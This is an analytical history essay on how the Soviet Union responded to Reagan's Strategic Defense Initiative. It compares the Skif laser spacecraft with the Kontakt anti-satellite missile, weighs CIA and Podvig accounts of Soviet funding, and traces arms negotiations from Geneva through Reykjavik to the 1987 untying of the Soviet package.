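It makes sense that doubts about SALT II, a treaty on offensive weapons, would help the case for defenses. Without the treaty, the United States could add warheads, which would put more Soviet silos at risk and make a system like Sambo more valuable. And if Washington was ready to drop one treaty, it might drop the ABM Treaty next, and the Soviet Union would then want its own designs to build from.

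The evidence for this explanation comes largely from the participants' recollections. Podvig cites the memoirs of Yuli Kvitsinsky, a Soviet negotiator, and a 2002 interview with Vladimir Dvorkin, who later directed the research institute of the Soviet missile forces. Neither is a record of what the leaders said when they approved the package. The SALT II debate also can't explain the contents of the package, most of which the industry had been working on for years, but it better explains why the leaders approved it that summer.

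The timing of the Soviet five-year plan may have mattered too. According to the CIA, major weapons programs got their capital investment through these plans, and large mid-plan changes were disruptive. A new plan was due to start in January 1986, so a ministry that wanted new laboratories and test stands had good reason to get its projects approved in 1985, whatever the United States did about SALT II. This is an inference from the dates, but it would help explain why the ministries put so many unrelated projects into one package.

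### Old projects and new money

Podvig concludes that very few of the projects were new, that most never went beyond paper research, and that the package probably did not measurably strain the Soviet economy. The most expensive items, such as A-135 and Energiya-Buran, needed no additional resources when they became part of the package.

The CIA's 1987 report appears to suggest the opposite. It describes a fivefold increase in funding for "space defense" research in 1984, when overall funding for science and technology did not change. It also mentions a man who claimed in November 1985 to have received six times as much money for SDI-related research as in 1984, and someone else who claimed to control a budget of several million rubles for the same kind of work. According to another report, the government was assigning top graduates of certain technical schools to military research on countering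 SDI and on building a space shuttle and space station.

Both accounts can be true, because a small budget can grow fivefold with little effect on a large one. Suppose the Soviet Union spent 100 million rubles on research in some group of institutes, of which 2 million went to space defense. A fivefold increase would bring space defense to 10 million. If the total stayed at 100 million, other research would lose 8 million and the economy as a whole would barely be affected, but a laser laboratory working on space defense could see a large increase in its funding.

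Podvig and CIA also measured different things. Podvig relies on flight tests and deployed hardware, which would not show an increase in laboratory work. CIA itself found no evidence of major new weapons purchases in response to SDI, and noted that research generally needs few resources compared with production. Some of the growth may also have come from relabeling existing work, such as laser research, as "space defense", as happened in SDI's own budget.

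The funding claims are weak evidence. Censors have blacked out the sources, so a reader can't tell whether the fivefold figure came from a budget document or a conversation. The report gives multiples without the original amounts, and the CIA admitted that it lacked the data to estimate total Soviet spending on research relevant to missile defense. The man who reported a sixfold increase knew his own budget, but he may have been exaggerating, and his laboratory may have grown at the expense of others. At most, these reports show that some Soviet researchers benefited from SDI.

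If the fivefold figure is right, the July 1985 decision cannot have caused the increase, which came in 1984. The increase could instead be an early response to SDI as the program took shape. That explanation would fit with the lack of any sign of SDI on the VPK's agenda in the summer of 1983, and with a Soviet reaction that began with research money before there was a government decision.

### The claim that Moscow already had its own SDI

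Supporters of SDI in Washington argued throughout these years that the Soviet Union had been working on the same thing for much longer. The argument was already in the January 1984 directive that Hoffman discusses. Nine days after the Reykjavik summit, Holmes (1986) used it in *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* to defend Reagan's refusal to trade SDI away.

In a discussion published in the Heritage Foundation's *The "Red Shield"* (1986), Frank Gaffney of the U.S. Defense Department estimated that half of Soviet strategic investment over the past several decades had gone to strategic defenses. James McCrery of the Defense Intelligence Agency said in the same discussion that the Soviets did not announce their programs, "but they do have them". He expected the Soviets to deploy any defense as soon as the technology was available.

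Some in the government thought the administration was not using the argument enough. The CIA's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, a memo dated 16 October 1986, includes a complaint that Reagan's speech after Reykjavik did little more than mention a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, although much more declassified material was available.

The argument was partly right, since A-135, Skif and the Terra-3 laser program all predate SDI. American analysts who suspected that the Soviet Union wanted to defend more than Moscow were also right, since one of A-135's planned successors had that purpose.

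But the spending figures covered much more than missile defense. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, contrasted more than $150 billion of Soviet spending on strategic defense over a decade with $20 billion of American spending, then conceded that a major portion of the Soviet money went to defenses against aircraft. The Soviet Union had a long border to defend against a large American bomber force, so this spending is weak evidence of work on lasers in space. McCrery also admitted that converting Soviet spending into dollars was very difficult.

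The same analysts overestimated Soviet progress on the advanced weapons. According to Time's *Soviet Star Wars*, an American government booklet estimated that several kinds of Soviet missile-killing weapon could be ready by the middle or late 1990s, or after 2000. The booklet also acknowledged that the West was ahead in the sensors and computers such weapons would need. Terra-3 had in fact failed, and by 1984 eight years of work on Skif had produced no hardware.

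The claim is also hard to reconcile with the idea that SDI forced Moscow into a new and ruinous race. If the Soviet Union had been running the race for decades, Reagan's program can't have started it. Fisher wrote that Soviet investment had already been rising since the late 1970s and that SDI "probably contributed further", which is close to what Podvig later found in the Kataev papers.

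## Two weapons compared: the Skif laser spacecraft and the Kontakt anti-satellite missile

In late 1984 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two weapons for attacking American satellites. Kontakt, approved on 27 November, was a missile that a MiG-31 fighter would launch into space from high altitude. Skif, which they redirected on 24 December, was a laser on a large spacecraft. The United States was already flight-testing a weapon like Kontakt, but its only counterparts to Skif were research projects and Reagan's stated goal. Comparing the two Soviet weapons is therefore a rough test of whether Soviet weapons decisions followed American statements or American hardware.

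### Skif waits for a laser

The Energia design bureau began studying Skif in 1976. According to Day and Kennedy's *Barbarian in space*, the engineers planned to build it around the core of a Salyut space station, launch it on the standard Proton rocket and leave room for a crew of two. Eight years later they still had no hardware, mainly because they had no suitable laser. The first choice, probably a hydrogen-fluoride laser like the one in SDI, had proved too complex. A Russian space encyclopedia that Day and Kennedy quote says the laser and its control equipment existed only as mock-ups or, at best, experimental samples on the ground.

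On 27 August 1984 the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, rather than keep waiting for a weapon-grade laser. Skif-D would carry a carbon-dioxide laser from Dreif, a project to shoot down reconnaissance balloons from a cargo aircraft. The government endorsed this plan in December and postponed the choice of Skif's final laser until 1986. Day and Kennedy date the Central Committee's approval to January 1986, but the December date is more likely because Podvig takes it from an official memo that he dates to 1985. The January decision may have been a separate one.

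The Dreif laser produced about one megawatt. Podvig says it was not of a kind that could be used against satellites, while Day and Kennedy write that Skif would have had enough energy to destroy them. Which is right depends partly on distance. Carbon-dioxide lasers such as Dreif emit infrared light with a wavelength of about 10.6 micrometers, four times that of a hydrogen-fluoride laser, so their beams spread four times as fast. If the spacecraft had a one-meter mirror with perfect optics, the formula used earlier for an American laser implies that delivering one kilojoule per square centimeter would take about 14 seconds at a range of 100 kilometers and about 24 minutes at 1,000 kilometers. A spacecraft with this laser might have damaged a satellite it had maneuvered close to, but it could not have quickly destroyed many satellites at long range.

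### The speech or the rocket?

Day and Kennedy call Reagan's speech "an instant kick in the pants" for Soviet space weapons. In their account, it gave officials in the design bureaus a political argument for more money for Skif and for Kaskad, its sister project armed with interceptors. This is plausible, but the effect was not "instant", because the ministry's order came seventeen months after the speech. By then SDI had an office and a successful interception.

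Podvig found no direct evidence linking the 1984 decisions to SDI. He thinks the most likely cause was Energiya, a new heavy rocket that could lift about 95 tons and was nearing its first flights. According to Day and Kennedy, the designers wanted to fly the Dreif laser with a second, auxiliary laser, and the two together were too heavy for a Proton rocket. Energiya was powerful enough to launch the new Skif, which also gave the rocket a payload.

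Both explanations can be partly right. The rocket explains the date better, while SDI probably helped the ministry get its way, as Podvig accepts. Kaskad was the same age as Skif, had the same purpose and could use SDI to make the same case for funding, yet it never got past the design stage. A good case for funding was evidently not enough by itself, although a laser may also have looked like a better match for what the Americans were doing.

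SDI's influence is easier to see in July 1985, when Skif became part of SK-1000, the space half of the Soviet answer to SDI. The leadership now wanted a spacecraft in orbit in 1986, even if only a mock-up. The Buran shuttle was late, so Energiya needed something else to carry on its first flight, and its designers considered a dummy payload.

According to the encyclopedia, Oleg Baklanov, the minister of general machine building, told the engineers a week later that a blank would be "undignified for such a space power as the USSR". He wanted something that would work in orbit for a week. The following week, the requirement rose to a month. More than 70 firms were working on Skif at one point, and nobody involved believed they could meet the 1986 deadline.

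The hurry did not bring a Soviet laser weapon any closer. The mock-up, Skif-DM, slowed work on Skif-D1, which was meant to test the basic spacecraft in 1987, and the main laser was not due to fly until Skif-D2 in 1988. Podvig attributes the hurry to the industry's wish to prove that it could build complex systems in space, which would help justify the rest of its expensive answer to SDI. That explanation fits the schedule better than a push to get a weapon against American satellites as soon as possible.

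### What the 80-ton spacecraft carried

Skif-DM was 37 meters long and weighed 80 tons. Its engines and power supply came from an older spacecraft designed to take crews and cargo to military space stations. Skif-DM had a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, and balloons that it would release and track as if they were enemy satellites.

The spacecraft also had vents for testing a solution to a problem peculiar to gas lasers. A powerful gas laser expels hot gas as it fires, and if the gas leaves unevenly, it pushes the spacecraft off its aim. The engineers planned to use a mixture of xenon and krypton for the test. American analysts would have recognized carbon dioxide as a laser's exhaust, but releasing xenon and krypton could pass for a civilian experiment on the upper atmosphere.

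Skif-DM had no main laser. It could have followed a balloon with its pointing beam, but it could not have damaged a satellite.

The Space Review's *Plagiarism in several space history articles* calls the Skif spacecraft "a prototype of a prototype", which is closer to the truth than many popular accounts. These often describe something more formidable, though they are right about the spacecraft's size and the Soviet intention to build a weapon. The Russian article *Суперпушка* ("Supergun", 2003) says that Energiya's first launch was supposed to put a combat station of unprecedented size into orbit. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) lists the "Skif/Polyus orbital laser platform" among the anti-satellite capabilities that the Soviet Union developed.

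The names have added to the confusion. Polyus, Russian for "pole", was a late cover name for the same spacecraft. Technicians painted that name on its side and "Mir-2", the name of a planned space station, on its front.

### A launch without its experiments

Space testing had been a central dispute at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, so by the time Skif-DM was nearly ready, a Soviet test of laser equipment would have weakened Gorbachev's case against SDI. In February 1987 the flight's state commission canceled the release and tracking of targets and the simulated firing of a gas laser. Day and Kennedy date the restrictions to January and attribute them to Gorbachev's allies in the Politburo. They also cite the encyclopedia's claim that the order banned all experiments.

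The engineers later received an order to remove several of the targets while the rocket stood on the launch pad. They objected that this was dangerous on a fueled rocket, and the order lapsed. When Gorbachev visited the launch site in May, he said tests should take place on the ground, not in space. The Politburo allowed the launch only at the last moment.

Energiya lifted off on 15 May 1987 and performed well. Skif-DM was mounted on the rocket's side with its engines facing the wrong way, so it had to turn 180 degrees after separating, before firing them. Instead it made two full revolutions and stopped with its nose pointing at Earth. The engines then drove it back into the atmosphere, where it burned up over the Pacific. The state news agency TASS fairly accurately reported the loss of a "dummy satellite".

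Podvig attributes the failure to a software error, as do Day and Kennedy, while Westwick attributes it to a faulty guidance sensor. The software explanation is supported by more detail, but both accounts of it rely on the Russian historian Konstantin Lantratov, so they do not independently confirm each other.

All work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September 1987, although nobody formally ended the project. Day and Kennedy say that the failure and the expense gave Skif's opponents the arguments they needed to stop it. The failure surely helped, but the leadership had removed the military experiments three months before the launch, so Podvig seems right that Skif had lost its political support by then. A successful flight might even have been worse for Moscow, because it would have complicated the campaign to limit weapons in space.

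### Kontakt copies an American missile

The American weapon that Kontakt copied was older than SDI. The U.S. Air Force history *Antisatellite Systems* dates the start of the weapon's development to 1975. An F-15 fighter would release a two-stage missile, which would carry a small homing vehicle into space. The vehicle would use an infrared sensor to find a satellite, steer toward it with small rocket motors and destroy it by colliding with it.

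The American missile that Moscow was now responding to was itself a response to Soviet satellites. Day writes in *Sword and shield* that American officials in the mid-1970s were increasingly concerned about Soviet satellites that put American forces at risk. Secure World Foundation's *US Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* explains that these satellites could track American and allied ships and help attack them.

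The Air Force launched the missile twice in 1984. The first flight, on 21 January, did not carry a homing vehicle. In the second, the vehicle's sensor aimed at a star. *The Flying Tomato Can*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, dates this test to 2 November and reports that the Air Force considered it only a partial success. Podvig, citing the aviation press of the time, gives 13 November. The Soviet Union approved Kontakt 25 or 14 days after the test, depending on which date is correct.

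The better-known test, in which the American missile destroyed a satellite, took place in September 1985. Some accounts of Kontakt mention this hit, but it cannot have prompted the Soviet decision, because the missile had flown twice and had not hit anything when the leadership approved Kontakt.

Kontakt closely resembled the American anti-satellite missile, and each flew on a modified fighter. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* says that the first version of Kontakt would reach satellites at altitudes of 120 to 600 kilometers. The American missile had a ceiling of 563 kilometers. Podvig says Kontakt was clearly a direct response to the American system.

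The Soviet government could hardly have prepared the decision in fourteen days, because approving a new weapon required a proposal, a list of contractors and the agreement of several ministries. The January flight, or the American program's steady progress over several years, more likely started the work in Moscow, though the second flight may have helped to get the decision signed.

Kontakt's sponsors justified it with what Podvig calls a proven argument, that the Soviet Union had to have systems like those of the United States. They did not present the missile as an answer to SDI. Podvig found that officials still listed Kontakt separately after other anti-satellite projects had acquired an anti-SDI label. In 1987 the Ministry of Radio Industry put Kontakt into a wider program for attacking SDI's satellites, but by then the project was almost three years old.

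Soviet industry built at least six MiG-31D aircraft, according to Secure World Foundation. Sources disagree about how far testing of the missile went. *Russian Air-Launched Missile Identified as Antisatellite Weapon*, from the think tank CSIS, says the Soviet Union successfully tested the missile from a MiG-31D in 1985. Podvig says some elements were reportedly tested that year, but the interceptor never reached the flight tests planned for 1989. The Space Review's *Burevestnik* mentions reports of flights with the missile in the late 1980s and early 1990s, none of them aimed at a satellite.

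The 1985 claim is hard to believe because it would mean a successful test within 13 months of approval and four years ahead of schedule. It may be a garbled account of the component tests. The later flights are easier to reconcile with Podvig's account if the aircraft carried the missile without launching it.

### What the comparison supports

The table applies the four questions to each weapon.

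| Question | Skif | Kontakt |
|---|---|---|
| Did it begin before the speech? | Yes, in 1976 | No, the government approved it in November 1984 |
| What came just before the decision? | SDI's first year as a program and the approach of Energiya's first flight | The second flight of the American missile |
| Who asked for it and gained by it? | The Ministry of General Machine Building, which also needed a payload for Energiya | Design bureaus under the Ministry of Radio Industry |
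| Did it change money and hardware? | Yes, but the result was a mock-up without a weapon | Yes, at least six aircraft and an interceptor with a disputed test record |

Kontakt supports the view that American weapons prompted specific Soviet copies. It was a new project that closely matched a weapon the Americans were flying, and its sponsors said so inside the government. Skif predated Reagan's speech. The speech and SDI gave the ministry a better argument for funding Skif, but could not provide the laser it lacked.

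Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially since Podvig chose these two to illustrate a pattern he had already found. The dates are also inconclusive. The government approved the new plan for Skif on 24 December, only 41 days after the second American missile test, so timing alone could suggest that the test prompted Skif as well.

Kontakt was also easier to build than Skif. It needed a missile and a version of an existing fighter, while Skif needed a laser that neither superpower had. Soviet leaders could therefore have copied the F-15 missile sooner even if the speech had frightened them much more. A fairer comparison would include an American announcement of a weapon that was easy to copy, or an American test of one that was very hard to build.

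Kontakt's sponsors may have been concerned about SDI even though their case for the missile did not mention it. Officials use the arguments that work, and Kontakt's designers did not need Reagan's speech because they could point to an American missile of the same kind. Skif's designers could not make a similar argument, since the United States had no laser in orbit.

### Did Soviet weapons usually follow American ones?

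American intelligence had asked this about Soviet weapons in general a year before either decision. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the American intelligence agencies, wrote *The Strategic Weapons Spiral* (1983) in response to a Soviet booklet claiming that Moscow had never been the first to develop a new type of weapon. The paper compared the start dates of Soviet and American programs for strategic offensive weapons, but did not cover missile defenses or anti-satellite weapons.

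The council found that every major publicized American strategic weapons program had a Soviet counterpart, with the probable exception of the Stealth bomber. Some of the Soviet programs, including the Typhoon missile submarine, the Blackjack bomber and long-range cruise missiles, had probably started after the American ones. But the council could not say whether the American programs had caused them, because the Soviet military's own needs could have justified each one.

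The Soviet Union also described its SS-X-24 missile as a response to the American MX, but the council estimated that Soviet leaders had decided on the SS-X-24 first. The council listed at least ten other new or modernized Soviet missiles that had no American counterpart.

These findings refute the claim that Moscow only ever reacted. They are weaker evidence against reaction in general, because the council was mostly looking for Soviet copies of American weapons. A mobile missile with no American equivalent could still be a response to accurate American warheads, since it is much harder to hit than a silo.

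The start dates are also estimates. Analysts worked backward from what they could observe, relying on the Soviet industry's orderly schedules. If a program normally took ten years and analysts saw its first test in 1983, they would date its start to 1973. But if engineers had rushed it through in six years to answer an American weapon begun in 1975, the program would have started in 1977, and the analysts would have mistaken a response for an independent project.

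The council also made the political complaint that public ignorance of Soviet programs helped Moscow restrain American ones. Censors have removed many of its sources, so readers can't check how firm the dates were.

Soviet rules required designers to compare every major project with the best foreign technology before it could go ahead. The National Intelligence Council judged that weapons like those the United States was developing were "probably easier to get authorized" than weapons of unique Soviet design. Podvig later found almost exactly this argument behind Kontakt. An American program could therefore shape a Soviet one by making a ministry's request harder to refuse, even if nobody in the ministry felt more threatened.

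The council also drew the bolder conclusion that if Moscow felt obliged to match American programs, it might be vulnerable to deception about American progress and to strategies that imposed costs on it. Kontakt is poor evidence for the deception idea, because the American missile was real. Skif is slightly better evidence for imposing costs, since dozens of firms spent two years on a spacecraft that could not shoot. But the pressure for it came largely from a Soviet ministry that had wanted a laser in orbit since 1976 and needed a payload for a new rocket.

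## Arms talks from Geneva to Reykjavik and after

In November 1984, the same month it approved Kontakt, the Soviet leadership agreed to resume the arms talks it had abandoned a year earlier. Negotiators would discuss space weapons, long-range (strategic) forces and intermediate-range missiles in parallel. Moscow would not cut its offensive missiles unless the two countries also limited missile defenses, a condition usually called linkage.

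Linkage made military sense because a defense becomes more effective as the other country's arsenal shrinks. Suppose again that country B has 5,000 warheads, that country A can destroy 90 percent of them on the ground, and that A has 400 interceptors that never miss. B has 500 warheads left after the strike and can still land 100 in retaliation. If both countries halve their arsenals and A can still destroy 90 percent of B's, B has 250 left and the interceptors stop them all. A Soviet planner could therefore want deep cuts and still refuse them while the United States was free to build a defense.

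### Did SDI bring Moscow back to the talks?

Podvig cites the memoirs of Secretary of State George Shultz for the view that SDI helped restart the talks, mainly because the Soviet Union insisted that they cover space weapons. There is a good case for this. The Soviets had walked out when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and they came back while those missiles were still there. In the meantime they had asked for negotiations on banning weapons in space. When Washington replied in July 1984 that it would talk without preconditions but wanted to include offensive weapons, Moscow rejected that format. Reagan repeated the offer at the United Nations in September, and two months later Moscow accepted talks on all three subjects.

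Podvig argues instead that Moscow wanted to deal with space weapons first because it believed in linkage regardless of SDI. If stopping SDI had been the main goal, Soviet negotiators should have offered something for it, such as a softer position on strategic forces or on the missiles in Europe. They offered nothing significant beyond their 1983 positions. Podvig thinks SDI probably made the return to talks harder, since the two governments first had to agree on what to discuss.

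Podvig's evidence that Soviet positions had not changed comes mostly from books by former Soviet negotiators and officers, who had reason to deny that American pressure had moved them. His argument also overlooks that a government can return to talks to obstruct a rival's program without making concessions, and in 1984 Moscow had every reason to ask for a ban before offering anything in return. His stronger finding is that internal estimates by the Soviet military and defense industry did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985, after the decision to resume talks.

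SDI probably influenced what Moscow wanted to talk about more than whether it would talk. Podvig reports only one change in the Soviet position, and it was small. At a General Staff meeting on 27 October 1984, participants suggested that if negotiators agreed on missile cuts before space weapons, the two countries could delay the cuts until the space talks were finished. Moscow no longer insisted on settling space weapons first, but it still would not cut missiles without limits on defenses.

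### The Geneva summit and the plan to abolish nuclear weapons

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They did not resolve their dispute over SDI, but they agreed to speed up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, as Reagan recalled in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Gorbachev had apparently accepted that an agreement on one group of missiles might come before agreement on the rest.

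Two months later, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace this plan to Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, who was already preparing it in secret in spring 1985. (INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces.) In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. The plan also called for a ban on space weapons and strict observance of the ABM Treaty.

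According to Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, the officers who drafted the plan thought there was almost no chance the Americans would accept it. Another Soviet general recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. Grachev thinks Gorbachev also saw that the military would find it hard to oppose deep cuts that its own chief had proposed.

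Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". But most of the allies and much of his own government opposed the proposal, and his reply in February 1986 dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

In March Gorbachev asked his advisers whether "we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI", but he did not act on this idea for almost a year. That October he demanded tighter limits on SDI than he ever had before.

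### What was on offer at Reykjavik

Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik meeting in a letter of 15 September 1986. The Americans expected little from it. In their briefing papers, published in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), they anticipated at best a compromise between an American ceiling of 5,500 ballistic-missile warheads and a Soviet one of 6,400. Gorbachev was planning a much bigger proposal. He told his staff to prepare a position that had "breakthrough potential" and took American interests into account, and he was ready to make concessions on intermediate-range missiles and on British and French nuclear weapons.

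Gorbachev arrived with a package proposal under which both countries would halve their strategic weapons, eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe and promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. By the last afternoon, 12 October, the two governments were exchanging drafts that went further. The table compares the Soviet draft with the final American one, both taken from the American record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986).

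| Issue | Soviet draft | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Neither country withdraws for ten years | Neither country withdraws for ten years |
| Testing | No testing of space-based components in space; research and testing only in laboratories | Research, development and testing "which is permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
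| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the remaining strategic arms, including bombers | Eliminate the remaining ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either country may deploy defenses, unless they agree otherwise |

The difference over bombers mattered because the United States had a large bomber force, which its draft would have let it keep after the missiles were gone. The difference nearly disappeared within minutes, when Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." None of them worked out how, or asked what Britain, France or China would do.

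Both drafts promised to observe the ABM Treaty, but the two governments still disagreed about what testing it allowed. Article V bars testing space-based defenses. The Reagan administration had adopted a broader interpretation, under which this ban did not cover defenses such as lasers, which worked on different physical principles from the systems of 1972. The phrase "permitted by the ABM Treaty" therefore did not settle which tests were allowed, and Reagan suggested leaving the question to a later meeting in Washington. Gorbachev replied that there would be no package without an answer.

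Reagan complained in his later directive that the Soviets were trying to make the treaty more restrictive than it was. His complaint had some basis, since the treaty has no provision on laboratories. But his interpretation would have removed most of the ban on testing defenses in space, and Gorbachev had reason to want that ban in writing before he scrapped any missiles.

### Why each leader refused

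Reagan told Gorbachev that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI. He said conservatives at home were already "kicking his brains out", and that accepting the laboratory limit would hurt him badly. He also wanted a defense in case a madman built nuclear missiles after everyone else had given them up. Research might begin in a laboratory, he argued, but eventually "you must go outdoors" to test the results. He had already agreed to delay deployment for ten years, and he asked Gorbachev to allow testing outside the laboratory as a personal favor.

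Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. He said he could not go home and announce that the Soviet Union would start destroying its missiles while the United States tested a defense that might be ready in ten years. People would call him a *durak*, a fool. He repeatedly denied wanting to bury SDI and said ten years of laboratory work should be enough.

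Reagan's best argument was that after ten years no missiles would be left for a defense to threaten. This was true only if both countries finished the cuts. If they stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have a much smaller arsenal and the United States would have years of tests behind it, which linkage was meant to prevent. By the same reasoning, if the missiles were really going to disappear, the United States could have accepted a delay in testing a defense against them.

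These explanations come from a transcript, so they show what each leader wanted the other to believe. The record of what they said is reliable. Savranskaya and Blanton found no direct contradictions between the American and Soviet transcripts, though the Soviet one includes a sour exchange at the end that the American one omits.

The advice Gorbachev received helps explain why he insisted on confining testing to the laboratory. Yonas quotes Soviet briefing material warning that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses, and advising Gorbachev to delay the American program to gain time for similar Soviet work. His advisers repeatedly told him to allow no American testing outside the laboratory. Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States had already developed a successful technology. Shultz was recalling another man's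 beliefs after 28 years, but the briefings are consistent with his account. They also suggest that Gorbachev was hearing from people who wanted a Soviet program as well as from skeptical scientists.

Yonas suspects another motive. He thinks Gorbachev worried even more about his own weapons industry, led by Oleg Baklanov, than about the Americans, and hoped that a laboratory limit would also stop the launch of the Skif-DM spacecraft. Podvig agrees that the leadership tried to limit the American program partly to restrain its own industry. The link to Skif-DM is speculative, however. Yonas cites no document in which Gorbachev makes it, and he puts Gorbachev's visit to the launch site "shortly after" Reykjavik, although it took place seven months later. Gorbachev could also restrict the flight without a treaty, as the government did in early 1987 by canceling the weapons experiments.

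### The value of a promise about unbuilt weapons

The Soviet Union would have destroyed existing missiles in exchange for limits on weapons that had not been built. During the overnight staff talks, Georgii Arbatov told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust". Reagan had tried to build that trust by offering to share SDI, but Gorbachev did not believe him, since the United States would not even share milking machines. Reagan gave up nothing by making the offer, and a later president or Congress could have refused to honor it. Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted. He would at least have forced Reagan to either defend the idea against his own military or withdraw it.

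A ban on tests in space would have required less trust. Each country could watch the other's launches, and the cuts would have taken ten years, so Moscow could have stopped destroying missiles if it saw a forbidden test. The first American draft of the afternoon would have kept the limits on defenses in force only as long as the reductions continued at the agreed pace. Laboratory work would have been much harder to check, but the Soviets were willing to allow it.

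Moscow would have gained mostly delay. Its own experts did not expect prototype beam weapons before about 2000, so a ban on testing them until 1996 would have blocked little. It would have restricted interceptors more, since they were closer to being ready and would need flight tests.

For the same reason, Americans disagreed about how much they would lose by accepting the limit. Yonas thinks the program could have continued for years inside the laboratory, because the word "laboratory" left "plenty of wiggle room" and the scientists had enough unsolved problems to work on. Before the summit, Shultz had advised Reagan to "give them the sleeves from our vest", meaning to trade away something the United States did not have. American hard-liners replied that Congress would not pay for a program confined to the laboratory. Yonas doubts this, because in his experience Congress tended to increase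 laboratory funding when arms agreements restricted nuclear tests. But his specialty was directed energy, which still needed much laboratory work, and the managers who wanted to put interceptors in orbit in the 1990s would have lost more.

Reagan admitted that the United States might never build SDI, perhaps because it would be too expensive. Much of the program's value to him was that he had promised it. Gorbachev had staked his position at home on the opposite promise, so neither leader could easily bargain over the tests on their military value alone.

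### From "only the package" to separate agreements

Back in Moscow, on 14 October, Gorbachev told the Politburo that agreement on all the Soviet proposals was the only guarantee of Soviet security. According to minutes published by the National Security Archive, he warned the Foreign Ministry against tricks and insisted on "only the package".

Gorbachev's position on testing began to soften almost at once. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. The new position still prohibited tests in space, which Reagan had refused to rule out, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research. But the shift does show that there was room for compromise at Reykjavik.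 When the Soviets raised the subject with Shultz in November, he would not discuss it. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan and force out some of his advisers.

Podvig sees no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered "trading" its strategic forces for limits on SDI. Gorbachev did offer enormous cuts at Reykjavik and withdraw them when Reagan refused to limit the program, but Podvig argues that Moscow wanted the cuts anyway and saw limits on SDI as a condition for making them safely. The General Staff's 1985 plan gives this some support, although the General Staff already knew about SDI and had included a ban on space weapons. If Gorbachev had offered the cuts only in exchange for stopping SDI, he should have kept the missiles when he failed to stop it. He later agreed to cuts anyway, which is better evidence for Podvig's view than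 the 1985 plan.

Instead Gorbachev gave up part of the condition. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum that argued for "untying" the package and signing separate agreements. The Politburo approved the next day, and on 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from strategic weapons and SDI.

Intermediate-range missiles were the easiest part of the Reykjavik package to separate. Missiles based in the Soviet Union that could reach Paris but not Washington added little to the Soviet ability to retaliate against the United States, so an American defense did not make them more necessary. Giving them up would also remove the Pershing II, which Gorbachev described as "a gun pressed to our temple". He lost some bargaining power over SDI by separating them. He was also partly returning to what he had accepted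 at Geneva in 1985, and Reagan had called the Reykjavik package a "major step backward" because it retreated from that position.

### Why February 1987?

The best-known explanation is a speech by Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's most famous dissident. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986. In February Sakharov spoke at a disarmament forum in Moscow, with Gorbachev in the audience, and criticized both SDI and the Soviet insistence on a package linking it to missile cuts. Two weeks later Gorbachev untied the package. The journalist Frances FitzGerald credits the speech with ending SDI's hold on Soviet leaders.

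Westwick calls this story "mythology". Sakharov had left weapons work in 1968 and had been back from exile for only weeks. Savranskaya and Blanton note that many other participants at the forum also called for quick progress, and they find evidence in internal documents that other people mattered more in the decision. Gorbachev had also freed Sakharov and let him speak. A leader still determined to defend the package would have had little reason to give its most respected critic an international audience. The speech may have made it easier for Gorbachev to change course, because he could follow a Soviet hero's advice instead of simply yielding to Reagan.

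Yakovlev's memorandum is closer to the decision than the speech, and its argument is mainly political. He pointed to the strength of the Republican right and the approaching presidential election, and argued that if Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was in office, he needed to sign one on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible. The National Security Archive (2019) finds it surprising that Yakovlev did not argue from Soviet security or from SDI. He may have left out what Gorbachev already believed, so the omission does not prove that SDI had stopped worrying Gorbachev. But if new technical evidence had changed Gorbachev's mind, Yakovlev would have had good reason to mention it.

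Podvig gives more weight to technical confidence. In his account, Soviet leaders could pursue cuts once they knew they had cheap, practical ways to defeat an American defense. The planning had begun before Gorbachev untied the package. A memo of 27 January 1987 examined several futures, including one in which both countries halved their strategic forces and the United States then withdrew from all the treaties. Linkage was supposed to prevent this, but Soviet planners were now preparing for it instead of assuming that diplomacy had to rule it out.

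But the formal programs came too late to explain the February decision. The Defense Council did not receive them until July, and the government approved them that summer. The scientists' doubts alone cannot explain the timing either, because Velikhov's commission had reached its conclusion years earlier. Technical confidence better explains why Gorbachev did not reverse himself later in 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton add that the meetings with Reagan had reduced the sense of threat, which may explain why old technical advice had become more persuasive.

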